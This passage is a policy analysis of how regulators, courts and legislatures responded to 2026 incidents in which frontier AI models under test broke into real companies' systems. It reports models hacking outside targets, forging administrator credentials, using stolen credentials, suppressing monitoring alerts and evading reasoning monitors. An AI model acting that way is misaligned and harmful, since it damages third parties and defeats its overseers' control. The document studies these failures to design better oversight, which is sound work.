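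OpenAI's first disclosure left a lot out. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reports that Helen Toner, who runs the research centre CSET, called for far more detail "so we can learn from it". OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement. In the report, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that its models had been misaligned, that its safeguards had not covered these tests, and that some of the early signs should have prompted a faster response.

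Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found by the next day:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of a test, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems.
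- An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It disclosed that incident in September, about eight months after it happened.

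Anthropic's conclusions also changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet and the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had decided that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way. It regretted having used Claude's statements to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

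Meta disclosed less. In early August it said that a misconfiguration by Irregular, the contractor that had also run Anthropic's tests, had let a Meta model onto the internet, where it exploited a flaw in an outside service. Irregular called this the "exact same" problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). NPR reported that Meta would not give further details of what its model did (WUWM, 2026).

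Google's case also involved a test that Irregular ran. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes a news report that Gemini hacked three companies in May. Google confirmed this in September.

### Which incidents the laws would have covered

None of these accounts mentions a death, an injury, or damage close to $1 billion. The incidents therefore did not meet most parts of California's definition, and they would not have met most parts of New York's had it been in force.

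| Incident | Time from event to public disclosure | California and New York definitions | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 weeks from the first recorded internet access; 11 days from the start of the break-in | Probably below, but the deception clause might apply | Probably a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Anthropic, first three | Over three months for the earliest | Below | Probably covered |
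| Anthropic, fourth | About eight months | Below, on the details published so far | Probably covered |
| Meta | Not stated | Below, on the details published so far | Meta has not signed the code |
| Google | About four months | Below, on the details published so far | Probably covered |

OpenAI's case is the most borderline under the state laws. Its agents forged administrator credentials inside the company's network, which looks like deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI could argue that it had designed the test to elicit hacking, or that the incident did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The second argument is hard to reconcile with calling the incident a warning shot, but a cautious lawyer could still have advised against filing a report. Anthropic has a stronger argument that the deception clause did not apply, because it found no attempt by Claude to conceal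 evidence of its actions.

The EU code covers more, but a company could argue that it does not apply to unreleased models. OpenAI would have had difficulty relying on that argument alone, since the intrusion also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a pre-release model. Meta has only the Act's own definition to follow. It could argue that one break-in did no "serious" harm to property, though a theft of personal data might breach fundamental-rights law.

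CalMatters reports that Governor Newsom asked his agencies in September to consider reports on "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The resulting proposal would extend disclosure to cases like the Hugging Face incident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). But "loss of control" could be the wrong test. None of Anthropic's prompts told the models which systems were off limits, so a developer could argue that its models never exceeded a limit it had set. Irregular likewise said that Meta's case was not a "sandbox escape". A duty to report unauthorised access to somebody else's system would cover all these incidents, whether or not the developer had set a limit.

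A broader definition could have made a difference at OpenAI. If the law had required a report of unapproved internet access within 15 days, and the late-May observations had counted as discovery, OpenAI would have had to file by mid-June, more than three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A 48-hour deadline would have required the report by about the start of June. The regulator would still have needed someone able to recognise how serious the access was, which OpenAI's own staff did not recognise.

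### Why developers must also search

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six problematic runs, four of which attacked the same company:

141,006 ÷ 6 = 23,501, or about one run in 23,500

Someone who read 1,000 of these transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. They would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance of finding all three incidents, they would have had to read about 97% of the transcripts, because two of the incidents appeared in only one run each.

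Even the full review, which relied on an AI agent to search the records, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. That set included the January incident. That makes seven problematic runs, but the seventh was not among the original 141,006, so these figures can't be combined into a rate. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

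Under SB 53, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a duty to report does little if the developer has no duty to search. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents six days after finding them, but at least three months had already passed since the earliest. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours would speed up disclosure by at most 13 days, while a monthly search could have found the earliest incident months sooner.

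Earlier searches might also have protected other companies. Irregular, a contractor, built the tests behind all four of Anthropic's incidents and was involved in Meta's and Google's. If Anthropic had found the January break-in that month and told a regulator, the regulator could have warned Irregular's other clients before Gemini's break-ins in May. The same fault may not have caused all of these incidents, but a shared reporting system should detect this kind of pattern.

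The search can't rely only on what a model writes about its own actions. Anthropic tested new monitors that read its models' reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify nothing as real. Network logs would be less vulnerable to this problem, since they record which machines the model contacted.

### How low to set the threshold

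Regulators would get more warning if developers had to report incidents that hurt nobody. Whether they would also get too many reports, which is the usual objection, depends heavily on how the duty is worded. Based on Anthropic's search, a duty to report every sign of internet access might have produced 9.2 million reports from one company, nearly all trivial, while a duty to report confirmed break-ins would have produced four. Even the larger figure for OpenAI would be manageable. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, more than it had disclosed publicly.

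Security is a more serious concern because a report may describe a flaw that nobody has repaired. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and directs officials to consider cybersecurity before sharing the reports with other agencies. A legislature could reduce the risk further by keeping technical details out of the first notice. The affected organisation should get those details directly because it has to fix the flaw.

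Speed also makes reports less accurate, as Anthropic's change of mind shows. SB 53 protects false statements about catastrophic risk that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, so an honest early mistake need not put the company at risk. However, a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but doesn't have to. The EU code handles this better by requiring follow-up reports and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

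The hardest problem with incident reporting is that developers would be supplying evidence against themselves. American companies, unlike individuals, have no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate themselves, so the government can demand reports. But it also has to give developers a reason to report honestly. California's lawsuit against OpenAI draws partly on the company's own disclosures, so other developers have probably noticed that what they disclose can be used against them.

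Suppose a future law fined a company $1 million for a break-in and, as SB 53 does now, up to another $1 million for failing to report it. If the state had a 10% chance of discovering an unreported break-in, hiding it would cost the company $200,000 on average, while reporting it would cost $1 million. Cutting the fine by 90% for a prompt and complete report would reduce the cost of reporting to $100,000. American aviation uses a similar incentive. Pilots who report an inadvertent violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, with exceptions for crimes, accidents and repeat offenders.

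For unintended access, a law that took these objections into account might read:

> A developer must notify the regulator within 48 hours of having reason to believe that one of its models gained unintended access to another party's system, whether or not anyone was harmed. It must warn the system's owner at the same time. Within 60 days it must file a full account, and it must correct any errors it later finds. Every month it must search its records of training, testing and internal use, including network logs, and tell the regulator what it searched and what it found. It must include the number of blocked attempts but need not report each one.

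In July, OpenAI could have met the 48-hour deadline after linking its models to the attack. Anthropic would have missed it, since it took three days to notify the affected organisations. The 60-day deadline is realistic, because OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after its first disclosure. Counts of blocked attempts would let the regulator see whether attempts to get past the barriers were increasing before any succeeded.

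### Insiders who speak

Employees may know about an incident that their company has missed or decided not to report. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who raise certain concerns and from using contracts to silence them. According to National Law Review, covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

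To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue without having to persuade the attorney general to take the case, and can ask the court for an urgent order and recover legal fees.

These protections leave out most of the people who might notice a problem. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. In the hospital example, the protections cover a member of the developer's safety team but may not cover the network engineer who first notices the open connection, and they don't cover the contractor's employee who caused it. California's general law already protects employees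 who report legal violations, but SB 53 did not require most of the 2026 incidents to be reported, so an engineer who revealed one might not be revealing a violation. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

California's November proposal would extend the protections to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Including contractors makes sense because an outside company ran many of the tests that went wrong this year. Former employees may still fear a lawsuit or the loss of their shares. In 2024 OpenAI released former staff from exit agreements that had put their vested equity at risk if they criticised the company. California now alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

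The legislature could protect anyone who works or has worked on a developer's systems, whoever employs them, and cover reports of unintended access that hurt nobody. The main argument against a wider rule like this is that it would let more people take trade secrets outside the company. That objection would be strong if the law protected publication, but outside the company it protects only disclosures to government officials.

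OpenAI says that in May its staff noticed the agents' behaviour, but the warning never reached the people who needed it. Legal protection for insiders would not have solved that problem. An internal channel works only if someone has to respond, so the law could require the developer to send each report to a named officer outside the team concerned, answer it within a few days, and keep the answer for the auditor.

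## Investigating, penalising and stopping a developer

A regulator may hear about a break-in from the developer, an auditor or an insider. It then needs powers to find out what happened, make the developer fix the cause, and punish or stop the developer if it refuses. The EU has the most complete set of these powers for frontier models, and it began using them in August 2026.

### The EU's powers, step by step

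The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The table shows how the Commission's powers would apply to the earlier example, in which a model under test breaks into a hospital's server.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Use in the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Obtain the network settings, test logs and risk assessment |
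| Model evaluation | Test the model itself, or appoint experts to do so | See how readily it attacks systems outside its task |
| Corrective measures | Require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk | Make the developer isolate its test network |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Penalise a careless risk assessment or a false answer |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Limit or end the model's availability in the EU | Keep the model off the market until the developer fixes the fault |

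A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for false answers, according to Mondaq. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The Commission doesn't have to follow these steps strictly in order, because a company that ignores or misleads the AI Office at the first step already risks the maximum fine. A business that builds on another company's model can also prompt an inquiry by filing a complaint against the provider.

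The power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and the Commission has not named its recipients. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the 30-odd companies were asked about safety and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed, and if it is right, the Commission may have questioned far fewer companies about catastrophic risk than Arab 48's report suggests.

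OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their break-ins before telling the public in July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the Commission asked both companies for more details, including whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

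More than four months after the first disclosures, the case is still at the first step. That pace is normal for a legal investigation but much too slow to stop a failure while it is happening.

In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access to it. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access for an evaluation and fine a company that refuses. But testing a model shows little about the network it escaped from. Mondaq mentions powers to interview people and inspect premises only for certain AI systems, such as products that a company builds on its own model. If the AI Office can't use those powers for a model in training, it must rely largely on the developer's description of its own sandbox.

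### Whether the research exemption covers models in testing

The 2026 break-ins happened during training and testing, and Article 2 of the AI Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover the break-ins. The exclusion has a reasonable purpose, since legislators didn't want researchers to face heavy compliance work before they could run an experiment.

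The Commission reads the exclusion more narrowly. An official quoted by Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Bloomberg's sources suggest a third argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

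The official's version creates a problem for the Commission, because a developer has to isolate its test network before a model escapes. If the Act starts to apply only at the moment of escape, the developer may have had no duty to prevent it, only to report it and limit the damage. The life-cycle argument avoids this problem, but the plain words of the exclusion count against it. Although Article 2 says the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape badly.

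The Commission has a much stronger case for models already on the market, because the exclusion covers only activity before a model's release. OpenAI's intrusion involved one such model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as an unreleased one. The companies probably have the better argument for a research model that its developer never intends to sell.

They also have a defence based on dates. The Hugging Face break-in ended on 12 July, three weeks before the Commission could issue fines under these rules on 2 August, and EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission could answer that the violation continued because a poor risk assessment was still in use after 2 August. OpenAI's September incident happened after that date, but it involved an internal research model, for which the exemption is strongest.

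A legislature could avoid most of this dispute by attaching the duty to the developer instead of the product, as the earlier draft on unintended access does. A break-in harms the hospital just as much when the model is not for sale.

### How large the fines are

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is $600 million, or 600 times the $1 million maximum that California can seek for one violation of SB 53. New York can seek more than California from repeat offenders. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office gave the limits as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

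| Law | Maximum fine | Time in which the developer earns that much |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million per violation | 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, here $600 million | 11 days |

The EU's alternative of €15 million matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because 3% of turnover is the larger figure for companies above that level. A start-up with €100 million in turnover could therefore be fined 15% of its turnover. This makes sense for dangerous technology, since a small laboratory's model can do as much damage as a large one's.

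The American fines apply per violation, so they can add up to more than the maximum for a single violation. If a developer ran 600 hacking tests on connected machines after promising in its safety framework to isolate them, the state could try to count 600 violations. The developer would reply that it broke one promise. A statute should specify how to count violations, for example by counting each day or each test run separately.

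### Whether any fine can deter

If a company decides by comparing costs, a fine deters it only if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose isolating every test network would cost a developer $50 million in equipment and delays, and not isolating them carries a 20% chance of a fine. The fine would have to be more than $250 million to deter the developer. California's fine for a single violation would add only $200,000 to the expected cost, so the developer would save money by breaking the law. The EU's maximum fine would add $120 million, which is enough to deter it.

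When the possible harm exceeds what a developer could pay, a fine imposed after a catastrophe could add little deterrence, because the victims' claims alone would bankrupt the developer. A regulator therefore has to fine careless conduct before any harm occurs. In the earlier example of a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, which a large developer could pay. If the developer has a 20% chance of having to pay the fine, the fine should be $5 billion. That is a quarter of this developer's annual revenue and about eight times the EU's maximum.

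Few legislatures would allow a fine that large for a violation that had hurt nobody, and the probabilities used to calculate it are guesses. Three other changes would help. Regular audits raise the chance of detection, and doubling that chance has the same effect as doubling the fine. A court can make the company give up what it earned from the violation. The law can also penalise the executives who approved the violation, since a company's shareholders pay its fines while the person who skipped the safeguard may keep a bonus.

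Restricting a model can cost the developer more than any of these fines. If a quarter of its revenue came from the EU, withdrawing all its models there would cost about $14 million a day, exceeding the maximum fine after 44 days. Unlike a fine, a restriction also limits the danger while it lasts, but it only covers models on sale, so a ban on selling a model in Europe would not stop the developer from training a more dangerous one in Texas.

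### Liability and insurance

Liability gives victims a way to act when a regulator doesn't. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove that the developer caused the loss, so the developer may have to pay even if reasonable care would not have prevented the accident. Florida has sued OpenAI under both theories, as well as for nuisance and misrepresentation, over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The suit also names Sam Altman personally.

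Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), favours holding AI companies liable and objects to blaming the software. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* quotes him arguing that if someone tells a tool to do something, nobody asks what to do about the tool. His reasoning works well for misuse but applies less clearly to the 2026 break-ins. Nobody told the models to attack the real victims in those cases, but the developer still chose the task and built the barriers.

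The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that independent audits would let a court distinguish a reckless developer from one that suffered a true accident. Strict liability is the simpler rule for break-ins into other people's systems because a court wouldn't need to make that distinction.

A developer can't pay more in damages than it has, as an earlier section explained. As a partial solution, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that when a developer causes a modest harm in a way that could easily have produced a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the risk of harm too large for anyone to compensate. A hospital that lost $5 million might then recover much more, and the developer would pay for the risk while it still had the money. But a jury would have to put a dollar value on the risk of a disaster that didn't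 happen, so awards would vary widely.

Compulsory insurance would let a victim collect even if the developer went bankrupt. It can also bring in a private inspector, because the insurer would want to see the network it is covering. If a break-in costs $100 million and the yearly chance of one is 2% on a connected test network and 0.5% on an isolated one, the insurer should charge at least $1.5 million a year more to cover the connected network.

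Insurers are less useful for the largest harms, because they have no loss records for an AI catastrophe and could not pay for one. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Operators must buy about $500 million of private cover for each site, and all of them contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more. The law caps the industry's liability at the combined total, roughly $16 billion, and leaves any further compensation to Congress. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to watch each other's safety, but a similar cap would leave the public bearing the catastrophic risk that frontier AI laws address.

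### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit, filed on 16 November 2026, is the first by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other people's systems. The second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community, because its potential damage outweighs its social value.

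Attorney General Rob Bonta has to show that the harm was more than bad luck. His office calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test in a flawed environment models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

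OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson says the company has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI denies stonewalling the state, and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and found no other incident as severe. The argument that other laboratories share the problem is a weak legal defence, since a whole industry can be careless. It better supports a statute that applies to every developer. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

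The state wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of the roughly 80 admitted losses of control were one violation, the total would be about $200,000 per defendant. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by how many people a misleading statement reached. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

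A court order and a fuller account of events may be worth more than the money. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that a judge could require better monitoring and that the exchange of evidence before trial could reveal what happened. But a settlement could end the case before the public learns much. Nuisance cases can also take many years. Californian local governments sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019.

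Neither claim is under SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, and the accounts by IBTimes UK, the Associated Press and Reuters don't mention that law. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes. An earlier opportunity to use SB 53 directly came in February, when Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI had violated it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the allegation.

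California went to court over the most prominent AI incident so far using a consumer law and an 1872 nuisance statute. These general laws let the state challenge the conduct itself, whereas SB 53 doesn't prohibit a developer's models from breaking into someone's computer. To use SB 53, the state would have had to find a broken promise, a false statement or an unreported incident that met the law's narrow definition.

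SB 53 still has some use in cases like this, because companies have to publish what they do about safety and the state can compare those statements with the facts. But with a direct ban on unintended access, the state would not have to argue that a software test is a nuisance, and developers would know beforehand what they must avoid.

### When a broken promise is deception

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices without an AI statute. A promise is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choices. The FTC has applied this standard to voluntary promises for years. Mondaq's *Those AI Commitments From The Tech Companies Aren't*, a 2023 commentary on the Biden-era pledges, cites FTC cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow a US–EU agreement on data protection. State attorneys general have nearly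 identical powers.

The cautious wording of the White House Accord protects the signatories less than it seems to. Martin objected in the Council on Foreign Relations article that nobody can disprove statements worded with "believe" and "should", but the FTC considers the "net impression" of a statement, including what it implies. When a chief executive signs a safety accord beside the president and says the company is committed to it, a reasonable listener may well hear a promise.

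The December dates are easier to enforce than the promise about hacking. If a signatory has no external auditor on 1 January 2027 but tells customers that it has one, the FTC has a simple case. A company that misses the date and promptly admits it is harder to accuse of deception. After a break-in at a hospital, the FTC would have to show that the developer's statements about its controls were misleading, for instance because the developer knew its test network was open. It would also have to show that those statements mattered to customers. They might well matter to a bank choosing a coding assistant, but probably not to a student using a chatbot for homework.

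The FTC's power over unfair practices may fit the hospital better, because it doesn't require a promise. The agency must show that a practice causes substantial injury, that the practice's benefits don't outweigh the injury, and that people can't reasonably avoid it. The last condition holds for the hospital, which can't avoid an attack from a test it has never heard of.

In either case, the sanction comes late. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It first obtains an order, then can seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order from 2012. Enforcement through promises also applies only to companies that make them, so a developer can reduce its exposure by promising less, and one that never signed the Accord can't be penalised for breaking it.

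Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that a spokesperson confirmed an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on 30 September, the day after the Accord. The agency has not said whether it has found any violation. A federal plan directs it to avoid theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the agency has nevertheless continued to act against false claims about AI products, which suggests that a deception case is more likely than one about unsafe testing. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a White House task force, with Ferguson as a vice chair, is considering how to use existing liability laws against AI companies.

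### California's emergency shutdown order

Lawsuits and investigations take months, so California's November proposal includes a power to stop a model at once. According to UA.News, officials could issue an order, effective immediately, if they had "compelling evidence" that a model was about to cause a catastrophe or that people were seriously at risk of losing control of it. The developer could challenge the order in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

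CalMatters says the power is for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system. Developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down, because an order would achieve little if they couldn't.

American law has long allowed the government to act before a hearing in an emergency, though this may look unfair. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago did not have to hear the owner before seizing poultry that inspectors believed was rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. The case for acting quickly is stronger for a dangerous AI model than for rotten poultry, but a mistake would also do far more harm.

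The most serious objection to stopping a developer is that a sudden stop could itself do harm, because hospitals, banks and power companies use frontier models. The federal restrictions on Fable 5 in June, for example, ended up cutting off every user. Requiring officials to use the least restrictive measure should prevent this from happening again. If the danger comes from one training run, officials can stop that run and cut its network access while customers keep using the released models.

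Officials may also act too late. OpenAI itself noticed the Hugging Face attack only a week after it had ended, so no state official could have had compelling evidence in time. An external order therefore can't replace automatic halts inside the company, but it is useful against a developer that knows about a danger and keeps going, perhaps because a rival is about to overtake it.

Requiring "compelling" evidence is too strict for a short stop and perhaps about right for a long one. Suppose stopping a model for a day costs the developer and its users $500 million, and the feared catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the stop would prevent the catastrophe, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of catastrophe without it exceeds 1 in 2,000. Few people would call evidence of so small a chance compelling. A month's shutdown at the same daily cost would be worth ordering only if the chance exceeded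 about 1 in 67. The law could therefore let officials order a 24-hour halt on reasonable grounds, and require compelling evidence and a judge's approval to extend it.

A lower standard would make abuse easier. A governor could threaten a company that had criticised the administration, or order a stop to look decisive after an alarming headline. Requiring written reasons, an independent technical adviser and compensation for a plainly unjustified order would reduce that danger. Compensation shouldn't be automatic, because officials would then hesitate in the uncertain cases the power is meant for.

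Finally, the order would reach only computers controlled by someone under Californian jurisdiction. It could not recall open weights or stop a copy that a model had already placed on a server abroad.

### Sanctions for unintended access

A law against unintended access could match each response to what the developer knew and did:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Break-in despite reasonable barriers, reported on time | Pay the victim's losses; fix the fault by a set date; little or no fine |
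| Break-in through a fault the developer knew about | Fine of up to 3% of turnover, with each day the fault stayed open as a separate violation |
| Concealed break-in, or false answers to the regulator | The same maximum, plus personal penalties for those responsible |
| Missed deadline for fixing the fault | No training or testing that depends on the faulty barrier until an independent auditor confirms the repair |
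| Model still attacking, and the developer can't or won't stop it | 24-hour halt, which a judge can extend |

Under this scheme the hospital always recovers its losses, so the developer has a financial reason to prevent even break-ins for which it is not at fault. The regulator fines only carelessness and concealment, and a developer that reports promptly has much less to fear than one that waits for someone else to find out.

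## Why requirements are weakened, delayed or blocked

A legislature that proposed sanctions like these would face organised opposition long before any court applied them. Governor Newsom's veto killed SB 1047, but opponents often need only to get a bill's strongest clauses removed and its starting date postponed. Both happened to New York's law on frontier AI.

### How New York's law changed after it passed

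New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. Governors there can wait until the end of the year to sign a bill, and can refuse to sign unless legislators promise a "chapter amendment", a second law that rewrites the first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December and the amendment on 27 March 2026. The table compares the June 2025 text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the final text from the New York State Senate (2026).

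| Clause | June 2025 | March 2026 | Source of the final wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No deployment if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | Governor, copying California |
| Safeguards | Implement appropriate ones | Describe in detail how the company handles risk, and do it | Governor; legislators added "in detail" and "handles" |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Governor, copying California |
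| Distilled models | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No separate clause | Governor, copying California |
| Casualty threshold | 100 or more | More than 50 | Governor, copying California |
| Reportable incidents | Evidence of increased risk is enough | Mostly only after injury or catastrophe | Governor, copying California |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | Legislators, against the governor's 15 days |
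| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty | Governor, copying California |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Governor proposed a $1 million cap |
| Court orders | Attorney general may seek an injunction | Fines only | Governor, copying California |
| Regulator | Attorney general and emergency officials | New office that can write rules and charge developers | Legislators |

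Some changes strengthened the law. The final text lowers the casualty threshold and counts a model that evades control among the causes of a catastrophe. But it replaces the June text's ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model with a requirement that developers describe how they manage the danger and follow that description.

The change to incident reports may have mattered within months. Under the June text, a developer had to report a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk. That text would have taken effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after signature, and might have given the state a warning about OpenAI's agents before they broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI could have argued that the evidence was too weak, or that the model lacked the connection to New York that the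 Act required. The final text did not apply to these events because it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Hochul's stated objection was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The objection was reasonable, because the Act did not define "unreasonable risk" or "appropriate safeguards", and a company facing a $30 million fine would want to know what they meant. But the amendment deleted the duties instead of defining the terms, even though it also created an office that could have written the definitions.

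Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported, citing people who had seen the proposal, that Hochul first sought to replace the entire RAISE Act with California's SB 53, almost word for word. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes what legislators won back. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that venture capitalists had applied "a lot of pressure" and that the governor's office insisted on California's approach to incidents.

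According to the same newspaper, the pressure included text messages and over $100,000 of digital advertisements from a group that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz supports. A political fund with more than $100 million, some of it from OpenAI's president, attacked the other sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress.

It is harder to tell whether the money changed Hochul's mind. Supporters of the Act had also raised nearly $250,000 for her, and her spokesperson denied that donations affect decisions. Sources told Lapowsky that her proposal went further than the local industry group Tech:NYC had asked (*New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*). Copying a law the same companies already had to obey was also the easiest way for her to sign something. Tech:NYC (2025) praised the result for "reducing patchwork policy".

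Polls showed that 84% of New Yorkers supported the Act, which may explain why Hochul didn't veto it. But voters rarely follow individual clauses, and the bill had begun to lose provisions before it reached her. MultiState notes that earlier drafts included outside audits and whistleblower protections, neither of which was in the June text.

Drafters can make this kind of dilution harder by being specific from the start. A governor can plausibly call "appropriate safeguards" vague, but to oppose a ban on live internet access during hacking tests, she would have to argue that the tests should be online.

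### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government can also block state requirements through pre-emption, the rule under the US Constitution that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a statute, but a president can't do it alone.

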